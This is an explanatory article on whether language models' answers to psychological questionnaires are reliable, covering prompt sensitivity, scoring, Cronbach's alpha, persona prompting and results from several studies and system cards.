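# Prompting methods for making language models' questionnaire answers more reliable

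## What does it mean for a model's questionnaire score to be reliable?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given these models psychological questionnaires designed for people and treated the answers as measurements of personality, values or attitudes to risk. A questionnaire in which the model describes or rates itself is a self-report assessment. It is meant to measure a trait, which here means a stable tendency such as agreeableness or caution and does not imply that the model has an inner life. Developers who shape a model's character can use these measurements, as can social scientists who use models in place of human participants.

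A model's questionnaire score often changes when the wording or layout of the prompt (the text that the model receives) changes but its meaning doesn't. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. The prompting methods they have proposed to reduce it include personas, fixed answer formats, step-by-step reasoning, averaging over many prompts and forced choices between statements. Whether any of these makes a score more reliable depends on what "reliable" means, because the word covers several quantities, and one can improve without the others improving. Most of the research used models older than the strongest systems of late 2026.

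### One administration, from prompt to score

Most studies of personality in language models use questionnaires for the Big Five, a taxonomy of human personality with five dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. The *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* has 44 statements that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who". The IPIP-NEO is much longer, with 60 statements for each trait. Its statements come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection that anyone may reword, shorten or translate. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* describes a successor to the BFI that renames two of the five dimensions and adds 15 narrower facets. All three questionnaires use rating-scale (Likert) items, which are statements that the respondent answers on an ordered scale. The BFI's scale runs from 1 (disagree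 strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

A person can read a questionnaire's instruction once, but a model needs the instruction and answer options in its prompt, often repeated for every item. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) builds each prompt from three parts. The first is a preamble, which can include a persona prompt telling the model to answer as a described person (in one case, somebody who works in an animal shelter) and ends with a lead-in such as "Thinking about the statement". The second is the item, for example the BFI's statement about being talkative. The third is a postamble, which asks for a rating and explains what each number means. Researchers leave out the persona description when they want to measure the default model, meaning the model with no persona. Ideally, the model replies with a single digit.

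Turning digits into a trait score requires the scoring key, which shows whether agreement with an item indicates more of the trait (forward-keyed) or less (reverse-keyed). For extraversion, "Is talkative" is forward-keyed and "Tends to be quiet" is reverse-keyed. The IPIP scoring rule flips the scale for reverse-keyed items, which on a five-point scale means subtracting the reply from 6. If the model replies 2 ("disagree a little") to "Tends to be quiet", the reply counts as a 4. The table below scores a set of invented replies to all eight extraversion items of the BFI.

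| Item | Keying | Reply | Value after keying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is talkative | forward | 5 | 5 |
| Is reserved | reverse | 3 | 3 |
| Is full of energy | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Generates a lot of enthusiasm | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Tends to be quiet | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Has an assertive personality | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Is sometimes shy, inhibited | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Is outgoing, sociable | forward | 4 | 4 |

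The last column adds up to 32, and the mean of 4.0 is the model's extraversion score. A researcher who forgot to flip the three reverse-keyed items would have reported 3.5. The IPIP instructions use the sum instead of the mean, which changes only the units.

### Two ways to read an answer

The digits in that example came from generated text, but a researcher with access to the model's probabilities can use those instead. Before a model emits a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the researcher can compare the probabilities of "1" to "5" and take the most probable digit as the answer. Serapio-García and colleagues did this with Google's PaLM models. For the other models, where access to the probabilities varied widely, they used software that restricted the model's output to one of the permitted options.

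*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of getting an answer from generated text: restricted generation, which limits the output to the listed options, and open generation, in which the model writes freely and a second step classifies the text.

The option a model writes often differs from the one its token probabilities favour, even though the text is generated from those probabilities. A chat model may open its reply with "My answer is", so the first token is not an answer, and the probabilities of the digits at that position can favour a different option from the one the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports a mismatch in 51.4 per cent of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*,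 found no significant difference between the mean BFI scores from written replies and from predicted probabilities. The two results are compatible, because a mean over thousands of answers can hide many disagreements on single items, and the models and tasks also differed.

The method used to read a model's answers also affects how consistent they look. Ahnert and colleagues had open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families predict people's survey answers under four layouts, with the options written out or labelled by letter, and in normal or reversed order. They measured agreement across the layouts with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 when they read the first-token probabilities and 0.74 when they restricted the model to choosing one option. These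 models were simulating voters, not describing themselves, but the same risk applies to self-report, where part of a trait's apparent instability may come from the method of reading the answer.

### Four kinds of agreement

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it or using equivalent questions gives the same result. With a language model, at least four things can be varied: the run, the prompt, the items and their order.

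The simplest check is to send the same prompt again and compare the answers. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs are nearly guaranteed to agree. When tokens are picked at random, some models give more consistent answers than others. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compares ten runs for each of 340 simulated respondents on two survey items. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when all runs match and is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one item and 0.77 on the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or higher on both, so a prompting method could improve their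 agreement very little.

Psychologists who test a person twice usually let some time pass between tests. The nearest equivalent for a model is to repeat the questionnaire over a period in which the provider updates the system behind the same name. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the BFI every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, a period that spanned two versions, and found no significant shift in its scores.

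Agreement across equivalent prompts is a harder test. Here the researcher rewords the instruction or the item, relabels the options from numbers to letters, or reverses their order, and checks whether the answer changes. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) models its measure of paraphrase sensitivity on parallel-form reliability, the psychologist's term for agreement between two versions of one test. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) assumes that a person would answer a question the same way in either phrasing, and counts how often a model does. A prompting method has the best chance of improving this kind of reliability, since the variation comes from the prompt. If the method works, rewordings of the same questionnaire should give closer scores with it than without it.

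Agreement across items, or internal consistency, means giving compatible answers to different questions about one trait. A model that rates itself as talkative should also deny being quiet. Prompting can raise internal consistency too, but the increase can come from a response bias (a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says), which can make answers to different items correlate just as a trait would.

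The order of the items matters only if the model sees several of them in one conversation. According to IPIP guidance, order generally makes little difference for people, but the evidence on models is mixed. Huang and colleagues shuffled the BFI, presented 17 to 27 items at a time and still judged GPT-3.5-Turbo consistent, whereas Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, in *LLMs and Personalities*, reported large variability from shuffling the BFI's questions in models of different sizes. Putting each item in a fresh conversation, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, removes the effect of order, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in a long conversation, where earlier text is always present.

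A study can therefore establish one kind of reliability without establishing the others. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in their review, *Large language model psychometrics*, that models often show high internal consistency on closed-choice personality tests but low agreement between equivalent versions of the test.

### Cronbach's alpha, and who counts as a respondent

The usual summary of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it needs only two numbers, the number of items *k* and the mean correlation *r* between pairs of items after the reverse-keyed ones have had their scales flipped:

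alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With 10 items and a mean correlation of 0.3, the numerator is 3 and the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, which gives an alpha of about 0.81. In human data, the IPIP scale for industriousness has the same number of items and mean correlation, and its alpha is also 0.81. Many researchers consider an alpha of 0.8 good internal consistency.

Alpha rises with both the number of items and the coherence of the answers. With 60 items, the number the IPIP-NEO uses for each trait, a mean correlation of only 0.1 between items gives an alpha of 0.87. Comparing alphas between a short inventory and a long one is therefore risky. Serapio-García and colleagues add two other reliability statistics because of this weakness. They calculate alpha with an older form of the formula, which compares the variances of individual items with the variance of the total score.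 The two forms give the same value when all items have the same variance.

Either way, alpha depends on differences between respondents. A positive correlation between "Is talkative" and "Is outgoing, sociable" means that respondents who give a higher answer to one tend to give a higher answer to the other, so it can't be calculated from a single set of 44 answers. When people take the questionnaire, each person is a respondent, but with language models researchers have to choose what counts as a respondent, and their choices differ between studies.

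One option is to count each model as a respondent, so that alpha describes whether the items rank models consistently. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with 56 models, treating different sizes within one family as separate respondents. They acknowledge that it remains an open question what counts as an individual model, in the sense that a person is an individual.

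Other researchers use one model to simulate a group of respondents. Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 short biographies with five lead-ins and five wordings of the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Ye and colleagues describe this as treating the model as a population. An alpha from such a design measures how closely one model's answers to different items correlate as the prompt varies, and its meaning depends heavily on what the prompts contain. Most of the 50 biographies describe hobbies, jobs and favourite foods. *LMLPA* (2024), by contrast, reports alphas above 0.8 for GPT-4-Turbo after prompts that included 25 personality profiles derived from the Big Five themselves. If the prompt states the trait, a high alpha shows that the model applies a description consistently across items, which is useful for role-play but is weak evidence about how the model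 answers by default.

Repeated runs are the worst choice of respondents for calculating Cronbach's alpha. When each item has its own conversation, the differences between runs are random and independent across items, so the expected correlation between items is zero and alpha falls to about zero, however sensible the answers are. Serapio-García and colleagues raise a related problem. They call reliability figures from randomly sampled answers precarious because the randomness can affect each item's variance differently. A cleaner design keeps the respondents fixed and reports agreement between runs separately from alpha. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) reports both figures for 500 simulated respondents who each took the questionnaires twice. The correlation between the two sittings averaged 0.63 to 0.69, depending on the configuration.

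Because alpha depends on variation among respondents, it can be misleading in research on prompting. When the respondents are prompt variants of one model, some of that variation is the prompt sensitivity that a prompting method is meant to remove. If a model gave the same 44 answers under every variant, its scores would be perfectly steady, but its alpha would be undefined because the scores would have no variance. Alpha and steadiness can move in opposite directions, so a rise in alpha after a change of prompt does not prove that the scores have become steadier.

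### Steady and wrong

A score is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. According to Huang and colleagues, reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested, including Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410, gave the same number for every item of a 300-item inventory. A model that always answered 4 on the BFI would score 3.6 for openness and 3.1 for agreeableness on every run and in every item order. It would look more open than agreeable only because the BFI reverse-keys two of its ten openness items and four of its nine agreeableness items.

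Less extreme cases can be found when a model simulates a real person, because the researcher can look up the person's true answer. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 31 models answer on behalf of the same 30 people, 20 times for each person. On one item, a model answered 2 nineteen times and 1 once for a respondent who had herself answered 4. The correlation between a model's average answer for a person and that person's real answer had a mean of 0.05 across the models, and the highest was 0.26. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a clinical questionnaire. For 30 per cent of the combinations of item and condition, the score was identical in all 50 runs, yet the overall scores did not match the patients' published scores.

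A default model has no such answer key, because there is no person behind the ratings whose own answers could be used to check them. Evidence for validity therefore has to be indirect, and comes mainly from checking for response bias and comparing the model's self-description with what it does in other tasks.

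## How much do scores change when only the prompt changes?

In 2023, ChatGPT's average extraversion score differed by more than two points on a five-point scale between two prompts that asked for the same self-rating. In 2026, the answers of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with up to 14 billion parameters still differed by half a point to a full point on average between two equivalent prompts. Larger recent models seem to give more consistent scores, but the tests of them have been narrower.

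### The tests of 2023

People's personality scores hardly change when a questionnaire lists its answer options in reverse. In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed this stability as a minimum requirement for language models. They gave about 1,000 Big Five statements to five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX and two sizes of OPT. All five predate the standard use of chat training and were trained only to continue text.

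When the options were lettered A to E, reversing their order changed the scores of all five models. GPT-NeoX-20B's openness fell from 3.38 to 2.62 and its neuroticism from 3.60 to 2.38. Each pair adds up to almost exactly 6, as it would if the model always chose A, whether A stood for "very accurate" or "very inaccurate". In the original order, it chose A for 98.9 per cent of the statements.

Removing the letters made the scores stable, but only because the models stopped responding to the statements. Four of them chose "very accurate" for every statement, wherever that option appeared in the list, and GPT-NeoX-20B chose "very inaccurate" for 99.8 per cent of them. Their average scores were still close to human averages (3.38 for openness in most of the models, against 3.44 for people), because the inventory mixes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. When Song and colleagues left the statement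 blank, each model favoured the same option as before. After they rescaled the probabilities to remove this preference, the models chose a wider range of answers, but the scores again depended on option order.

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, tested chat models using prompts from three earlier studies by other groups. The first prompt gives the statement and then lettered options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". The second gives numbered options, starting with "very much like me", and then the statement. The third lists no options and asks for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). ChatGPT and the 7, 13 and 70 billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 answered 300 IPIP statements under each prompt, at a temperature close to zero, so random sampling can explain very little of the differences between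 prompts. The table gives ChatGPT's average scores, with a last column for the third prompt with its scale reversed.

| Trait | Lettered options | Numbered options | Number only | Number only, scale reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.48 | 3.32 | 2.57 | 3.60 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.35 | 3.30 | 2.53 | 3.53 |
| Extraversion | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.47 | 3.60 |
| Agreeableness | 3.72 | 3.08 | 2.68 | 3.22 |
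| Neuroticism | 4.27 | 3.20 | 2.52 | 3.55 |

Scores on all five traits fall from the first column to the third. ChatGPT appears both more outgoing and more anxious under the lettered prompt than under the other two, which looks more like a change in how it used the scale than a change in five separate traits. The last two columns also suggest this, because their scores for every trait add up to roughly 6, as they would if ChatGPT had given much the same digits after the researchers reversed what the digits meant.

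Gupta and colleagues ran 30 significance tests for each model, comparing its scores under pairs of prompts and pairs of option orders. The difference was significant in 29 tests for ChatGPT, 26 for Llama 2 13B, 24 for the 7B model and 19 for the 70B model. They also pointed out that a researcher can't solve the problem by looking for the best prompt, because without correct answers to check against, the researcher can't tell from the scores whether ChatGPT's extraversion is 4.57 or 2.47. Their experiment could not establish which change in the prompt mattered, because the three prompts differ in labels, punctuation, scale wording and the position of the statement.

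*You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* tested smaller changes with a simpler format. It put 693 questions from 39 psychological instruments to 17 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked for one-word answers such as yes or no. Some models' answers could not be compared across prompts because they were invalid. Falcon-7B, for example, went from answering every question validly to answering none when the researchers added a single space after the final colon. Replacing that colon with a question mark changed about two-thirds of Llama 2 7B-Chat's answers and 12 per cent of GPT-4's.

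The same researchers also rewrote each statement to mean the opposite, so a consistent model should change its answer. This complements the other tests, because a model that answers yes to everything will pass any test that only requires unchanged answers. Fifteen models gave enough valid answers to be included. When the options were in reverse order, all of them beat chance, and most gave the same answer more than 70 per cent of the time. On the opposite statements, ten scored close to chance or below it. The five that did better included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the two largest FLAN-T5 models. Every model did worse when the opposite statement contained no negative word.

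### Separating the parts of a prompt

The early studies could show that prompts moved the answers, but not how large the movement was next to a difference that ought to matter. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, put both in one design. They gave models five different personas, which should change the answers, and varied four other parts of the prompt in ways that should not. Each part had five versions:

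- **Persona wording:** the original description and four rewrites of it.
- **Task instruction:** five instructions based on published studies of personality in language models.
- **Item wording:** the original item and four paraphrases from a set that Tosato and colleagues had validated. "Is talkative", for example, became "Has a lot to say".
- **Option symbol:** 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, or x1 to x5.

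The four parts can be combined into 625 prompts for each persona and item, or 3,125 per item across the five personas. The researchers ran them for all 44 items of the BFI and for the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The 13 models came from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 4 families and had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters.

For each prompt, Schwager and colleagues read the model's probabilities for the five options, so an "answer" in their study is a distribution over the scale. They compared distributions using the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved multiplied by the number of scale steps it travels. On an ordered scale, this distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals, taken from left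 to right. In this invented example, two prompts ask about the same item.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Running total, A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Running total, B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.7, so the two answers are 0.7 scale points apart. Their means, 3.8 and 3.1, also differ by 0.7, but only because the probability moved in one direction. If one prompt puts all the probability on 3 and another splits it evenly between 2 and 4, both means are 3 but the distance is 1. So answers to single items can shift by 0.7 without the trait score shifting by 0.7, and shifts on different items can also cancel out in the average.

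The next table gives the average distance between pairs of equivalent prompts, with the persona and the item held constant.

| Model | BFI | Short Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.87 |
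| Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Larger models had lower displacement in the Llama and Qwen families, up to a point. In the Ministral and Gemma families, the smallest model had the lowest displacement.

In almost all the models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols affected the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the symbols. A researcher who tests prompt sensitivity only by paraphrasing the items is likely to underestimate it.

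### When the prompt outweighs the persona

To set these effects against the persona's, Schwager and colleagues divided up the variation among the 3,125 distributions for each item. They started from the total of the squared distances between all of them, then grouped the prompts by one component, such as the instruction, and calculated how much variation remained inside the groups. If 85 per cent remains, the instruction explains the other 15 per cent. They repeated this for each component and calculated what they call the artifact share:

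artifact share = variation explained by the four equivalent parts / (variation explained by the four equivalent parts + variation explained by the persona)

Suppose the instruction explains 15 per cent of the variation, the symbols 10, the item wording 3, the persona wording 2 and the persona itself 20. The first four add up to 30 and all five to 50, so the artifact share is 30 / 50, or 60 per cent. The other half of the variation comes from interactions, such as an instruction that changes the answers only when the options have letters. Interactions accounted for a large part of the variation in the actual data.

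For most models and most BFI items, the artifact share was above 50 per cent. The persona's influence grew with model size, but some items stayed above 50 per cent even at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item's artifact share was between 80 and 100 per cent in most models.

An item's artifact share can exceed 50 per cent even if no single change of wording or layout matters as much as the persona, because the share weighs four components against one. If all five had equal influence, it would be 80 per cent. The share also depends on how closely the personas relate to the traits. One persona is a 28-year-old who likes street photography, yoga and late-night coding, and Schwager and colleagues accept that such descriptions may contain too little about personality to anchor the answers. Personas that describe the trait directly would probably produce a lower artifact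 share.

Some of the "equivalent" versions are also open to dispute. One rewrite of the same persona mentions financial struggles and economic pressure, while the original mentions only a habit of putting off financial reviews. Schwager and colleagues reply that equivalence is easiest to contest for the rewordings, which changed the answers least, and that the instructions are equivalent almost by definition. But one of the five instructions tells the model to respond in a way that matches its description, which points to the persona much more directly than a request to rate how accurate a statement is. Part of the instruction effect may therefore be a reasonable response to a different request. The effect of the option symbols is harder to justify, because a person's character doesn't depend on whether the scale runs from 1 to 5 or from A to E.

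A low displacement can mean that a model is ignoring the prompt. Llama-3.2-1B barely reacted to changes in some parts of the prompt, but it barely reacted to a change of persona either, which suggests that it ignored much of the text, like the older models that always chose "very accurate". It did react to changes in the option symbols, which is why its overall displacement is among the highest in the table. Stability under rewording is a good sign only if a model's answers also change when the meaning does, and a study needs different personas or negated items to test this.

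The study is also limited because its models are small by 2026 standards and the researchers switched off reasoning, the step-by-step text that many current models generate before they answer. Reading the answers from probabilities may also have exaggerated the instability, since Ahnert and colleagues found much lower agreement across layouts with first-token probabilities than with restricted generation. Poor compliance with the answer format is not the main cause, because Qwen3-8B put only 0.1 per cent of its probability on anything other than the listed options and its displacement on the BFI was still 0.63. The researchers didn't test the options in reverse order. They also didn't give the same variants to people, so the figures have no human baseline.

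### Other recent tests, mostly on larger models

Option order, the subject of the earliest tests, seems to matter less in newer models. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) gave 17 models 15 questionnaires about authoritarian attitudes, with the options in normal and in reversed order. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and several with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across models, the share of answers endorsing authoritarian views in one order correlated at 0.93 with the share in the other, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. Answers to single items could still have changed without affecting these averages much. When the models wrote free answers for other models to rate, the correlation was lower, at 0.73. Some of that drop may come from the raters, which detected only 38 per cent of the authoritarian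 answers in a hand-labelled sample.

Models' answers to questions about their own welfare have been less consistent. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes an experiment with a self-report scale covering six aspects of wellbeing, including autonomy, personal growth and purpose in life. The models' responses generally varied across equivalent prompts, although they followed some patterns.

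Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model repeatedly chose between two tasks from a set of 3,600. Anthropic used the choices to rank the tasks by Elo rating, as in chess, and repeated the test with different framings. One was a casual paraphrase, another told the model that other agents would do the leftover tasks, and three asked for the most enjoyable, engaging or helpful task. Apart from the "helpful" version, the correlations between rankings were all between 0.73 and 0.89. The "helpful" ranking correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking of what the model preferred. This lower correlation is reassuring, because "most helpful" is a different question from "preferred", and a model that ignored the framing would have ranked the tasks the same way for both. However, the stability of the other rankings may not carry over to ratings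 on a scale, because the test used choices between tasks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, does report ratings. Another Claude model interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, about 25 times for each of 41 starting questions, and varied its style, persona and follow-up questions. A judge model rated the consistency of the answers 7.53 out of 10, where 8 means essentially the same position. Anthropic also compared interviewers that led the model towards positive answers with those that led it towards negative ones, and the model's rating of its own situation differed by an average of 0.69 points on a seven-point scale.

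Leading questions pressure the model as well as changing the wording, so 0.69 is not strictly a measure of prompt sensitivity, and Anthropic interprets it as a sign of robustness. But it is more than twice the 0.25 gap between the average ratings of Mythos 5.1 (4.41) and Claude Opus 5 (4.66). A gap that small could easily come from the interviewers unless both models face the same ones.

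## Does assigning a persona make the answers more consistent?

A persona that spells out a trait can make some models' self-ratings of that trait more consistent. The largest study of persona prompting, by Serapio-García and colleagues, instead used personas to make a model's answers vary, because a reliability coefficient can't be calculated from answers that never change. The study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Many of its coefficients are high, but what they show about a model depends on where the variation came from.

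### A prompt in five parts

The table takes one of the study's prompts apart.

| Part | Example | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Persona instruction | "For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description" | 1 |
| Biography | "I like to garden. I like photography. I love traveling." | 50 |
| Lead-in | "Thinking about the statement" | 5 |
| Item | "I see myself as someone who is talkative" | 419 |
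| Closing instruction | "please rate how much you agree", then the meaning of each number | 5 |

The biographies come from PersonaChat, a dataset of short self-descriptions. The items come from the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and four questionnaires about mood, aggression, values and creativity. Each combination of biography, lead-in and closing instruction serves as one simulated respondent, for a total of 1,250. Each respondent answers all 419 items, which makes 523,750 replies per model.

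The design also lets the researchers compare the BFI with the IPIP-NEO, because they can give both tests using the same combination of biography and wording. The gardener with the second lead-in and the fourth closing instruction has an extraversion score on each, so the researchers can check whether respondents who score high on one also score high on the other. If a model's answers varied only through random sampling, nothing would link the fifth run of the BFI to the fifth run of the IPIP-NEO.

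According to Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, generic biographies should not push the model in any particular direction, so its answers should be closer to a random sample of its training text.

### Results by size and training

The preprint tested five models from Google's PaLM family. The journal version covers 18, adding six Llama 2 models, two versions each of Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The newest of these dates from August 2024, so as of late 2026 all the results are for older models. Some of the 18 are base models, which were trained only to continue text. The others were also trained to follow instructions, which is called instruction tuning.

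Serapio-García and colleagues counted a trait scale as reliable only if it reached 0.70 on all three of these coefficients: Cronbach's alpha; Guttman's lambda 6, which measures how well the other items predict each item; and McDonald's omega, which measures how far the items share one underlying factor. The table gives each model's lowest alpha among the five IPIP-NEO traits. The last two columns give average correlations between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores, first for matching traits and then for different ones. If a test is valid, the first correlation should be high and the second much lower.

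| Model | Instruction tuning | Lowest alpha | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | no | −0.55 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | yes | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | yes | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | yes | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | no | −0.63 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | yes | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | yes | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
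| Llama 2-Chat 70B | yes | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | yes | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | yes | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | yes | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Instruction tuning mattered most. Flan-PaLM 62B, which was instruction-tuned, gave reliable answers, but PaLM 62B, an untuned model of the same size, did not. Greater size made the tuned models more reliable, though not at every step, and did not help the base models. One coefficient is not enough to judge reliability, since PaLM 62B's omega was above 0.99 for every trait while its alpha was negative for two.

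To test validity beyond the two personality tests, the researchers looked for relationships that psychologists have found in people. For example, conscientious people tend to value achievement, and in Flan-PaLM 540B the two scores correlated at 0.74. But the scores came from different questionnaires filled in by the same simulated respondents, so the correlation shows that answers were consistent across questionnaires. This is weaker evidence of validity than a match with behaviour.

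The correlations between different traits are also rather high, whereas in people the Big Five are only weakly related. Petrov and colleagues likewise found that correlations within the BFI were higher for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than for a large human sample.

### What the variation contains

A correlation depends on whether answers rise and fall together, not on how high they are. Suppose that, under three biographies, one model answers 1, 2 and 3 to "Is talkative" and the same to "Is outgoing, sociable". A second model answers 3, 4 and 5 to both. The items correlate perfectly in each model, so alpha is 1 for both, although the first model's average is 2 and the second's is 4. A researcher therefore can't use alpha to determine how extraverted a model would rate itself without a biography, or whether that rating would stay the same if the wording changed.

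Alpha does reflect the effect of the biographies, some of which are not neutral. One includes "I'm usually very shy", another "I'm a happy person", and a third says people notice how organised the speaker is. If a model applies the first description to every item, it will deny being talkative and agree that it tends to be quiet. Its answers will correlate as they should, but the shyness will have come from the prompt.

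Petrov and colleagues tested how much the choice of biographies matters. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 13 scales, five from the BFI and eight on mood, aggression and creativity. The models answered first as 150 PersonaChat characters and then as 1,000 people from a BBC survey, described mostly by demographic facts such as age, education and income. With the PersonaChat biographies, alpha reached 0.70 on all 13 scales for GPT-4 and on 11 for GPT-3.5. With the demographic ones, it reached 0.70 on only four scales for GPT-4 and three for GPT-3.5. The models and items were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the descriptions.

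A model can answer steadily and still get a low alpha, so the low alphas do not mean that the models had become erratic. Alpha depends on variation between people, and there is very little of it when a model answers almost identically for all 1,000 of them, as it might when age and income imply little about whether someone is talkative. In the larger study, Flan-PaLMChilla 62B never changed its answer to two IPIP-NEO items across all 1,250 combinations, and the researchers had to drop both items before they could calculate alpha.

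Test length also affects alpha. For extraversion, GPT-3.5's alpha was 0.58 in Petrov and colleagues' study and 0.92 in Serapio-García and colleagues' study. The second study's scale rates these "poor" and "excellent". The first figure comes from the BFI's eight extraversion items and the second from the IPIP-NEO's 60. By the formula for standardised alpha, 0.92 over 60 items implies a mean correlation of 0.16 between items, and the same correlation over eight items gives an alpha of 0.61. The two studies may therefore have found almost the same level of agreement between items.

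The sample also has fewer than 1,250 independent respondents. Each biography appears 25 times with slightly different wording around it, and Serapio-García and colleagues accept that such duplicates do not supply the random individual variation that factor analysis requires. Two of the 50 biographies also consist of the same five sentences about a man called Tom in a different order. The effective number of respondents is probably closer to 50, which makes little difference to a correlation of 0.90 but makes the weaker correlations less certain than their significance levels imply.

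The duplicates are only a mild check on prompt sensitivity, because the lead-ins are near-synonyms ("Considering the statement", "Regarding the statement") and, for both personality tests, all five closing instructions number the options from 1 to 5 in the same order. When Schwager and colleagues used more varied prompts, wording and layout together had more effect than the persona on most BFI items.

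Coherent answers may also reflect what a model has learned about questionnaires. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, found that models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted these correlations better than most laypeople and academic experts. A model that can do this can keep a character's answers consistent without having any traits of its own. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote items to give fewer clues about what they measured. Answers to items about the same value became less consistent. Instruction tuning strengthened the expected pattern on the original items but not on the rewritten ones, so tuned models may have done so much better in the table partly because they are better at recognising what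 an item is about.

### What the authors claim

Serapio-García and colleagues describe their method as a way to quantify personality traits that people may perceive in a model's outputs. They limit their conclusion to the outputs of some models "under specific prompting configurations" and do not claim that a model has a personality as a person does. In St John's College's announcement of the journal article, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García calls it "a loaded question" whether models have a personality at all. He also warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively under the same prompts.

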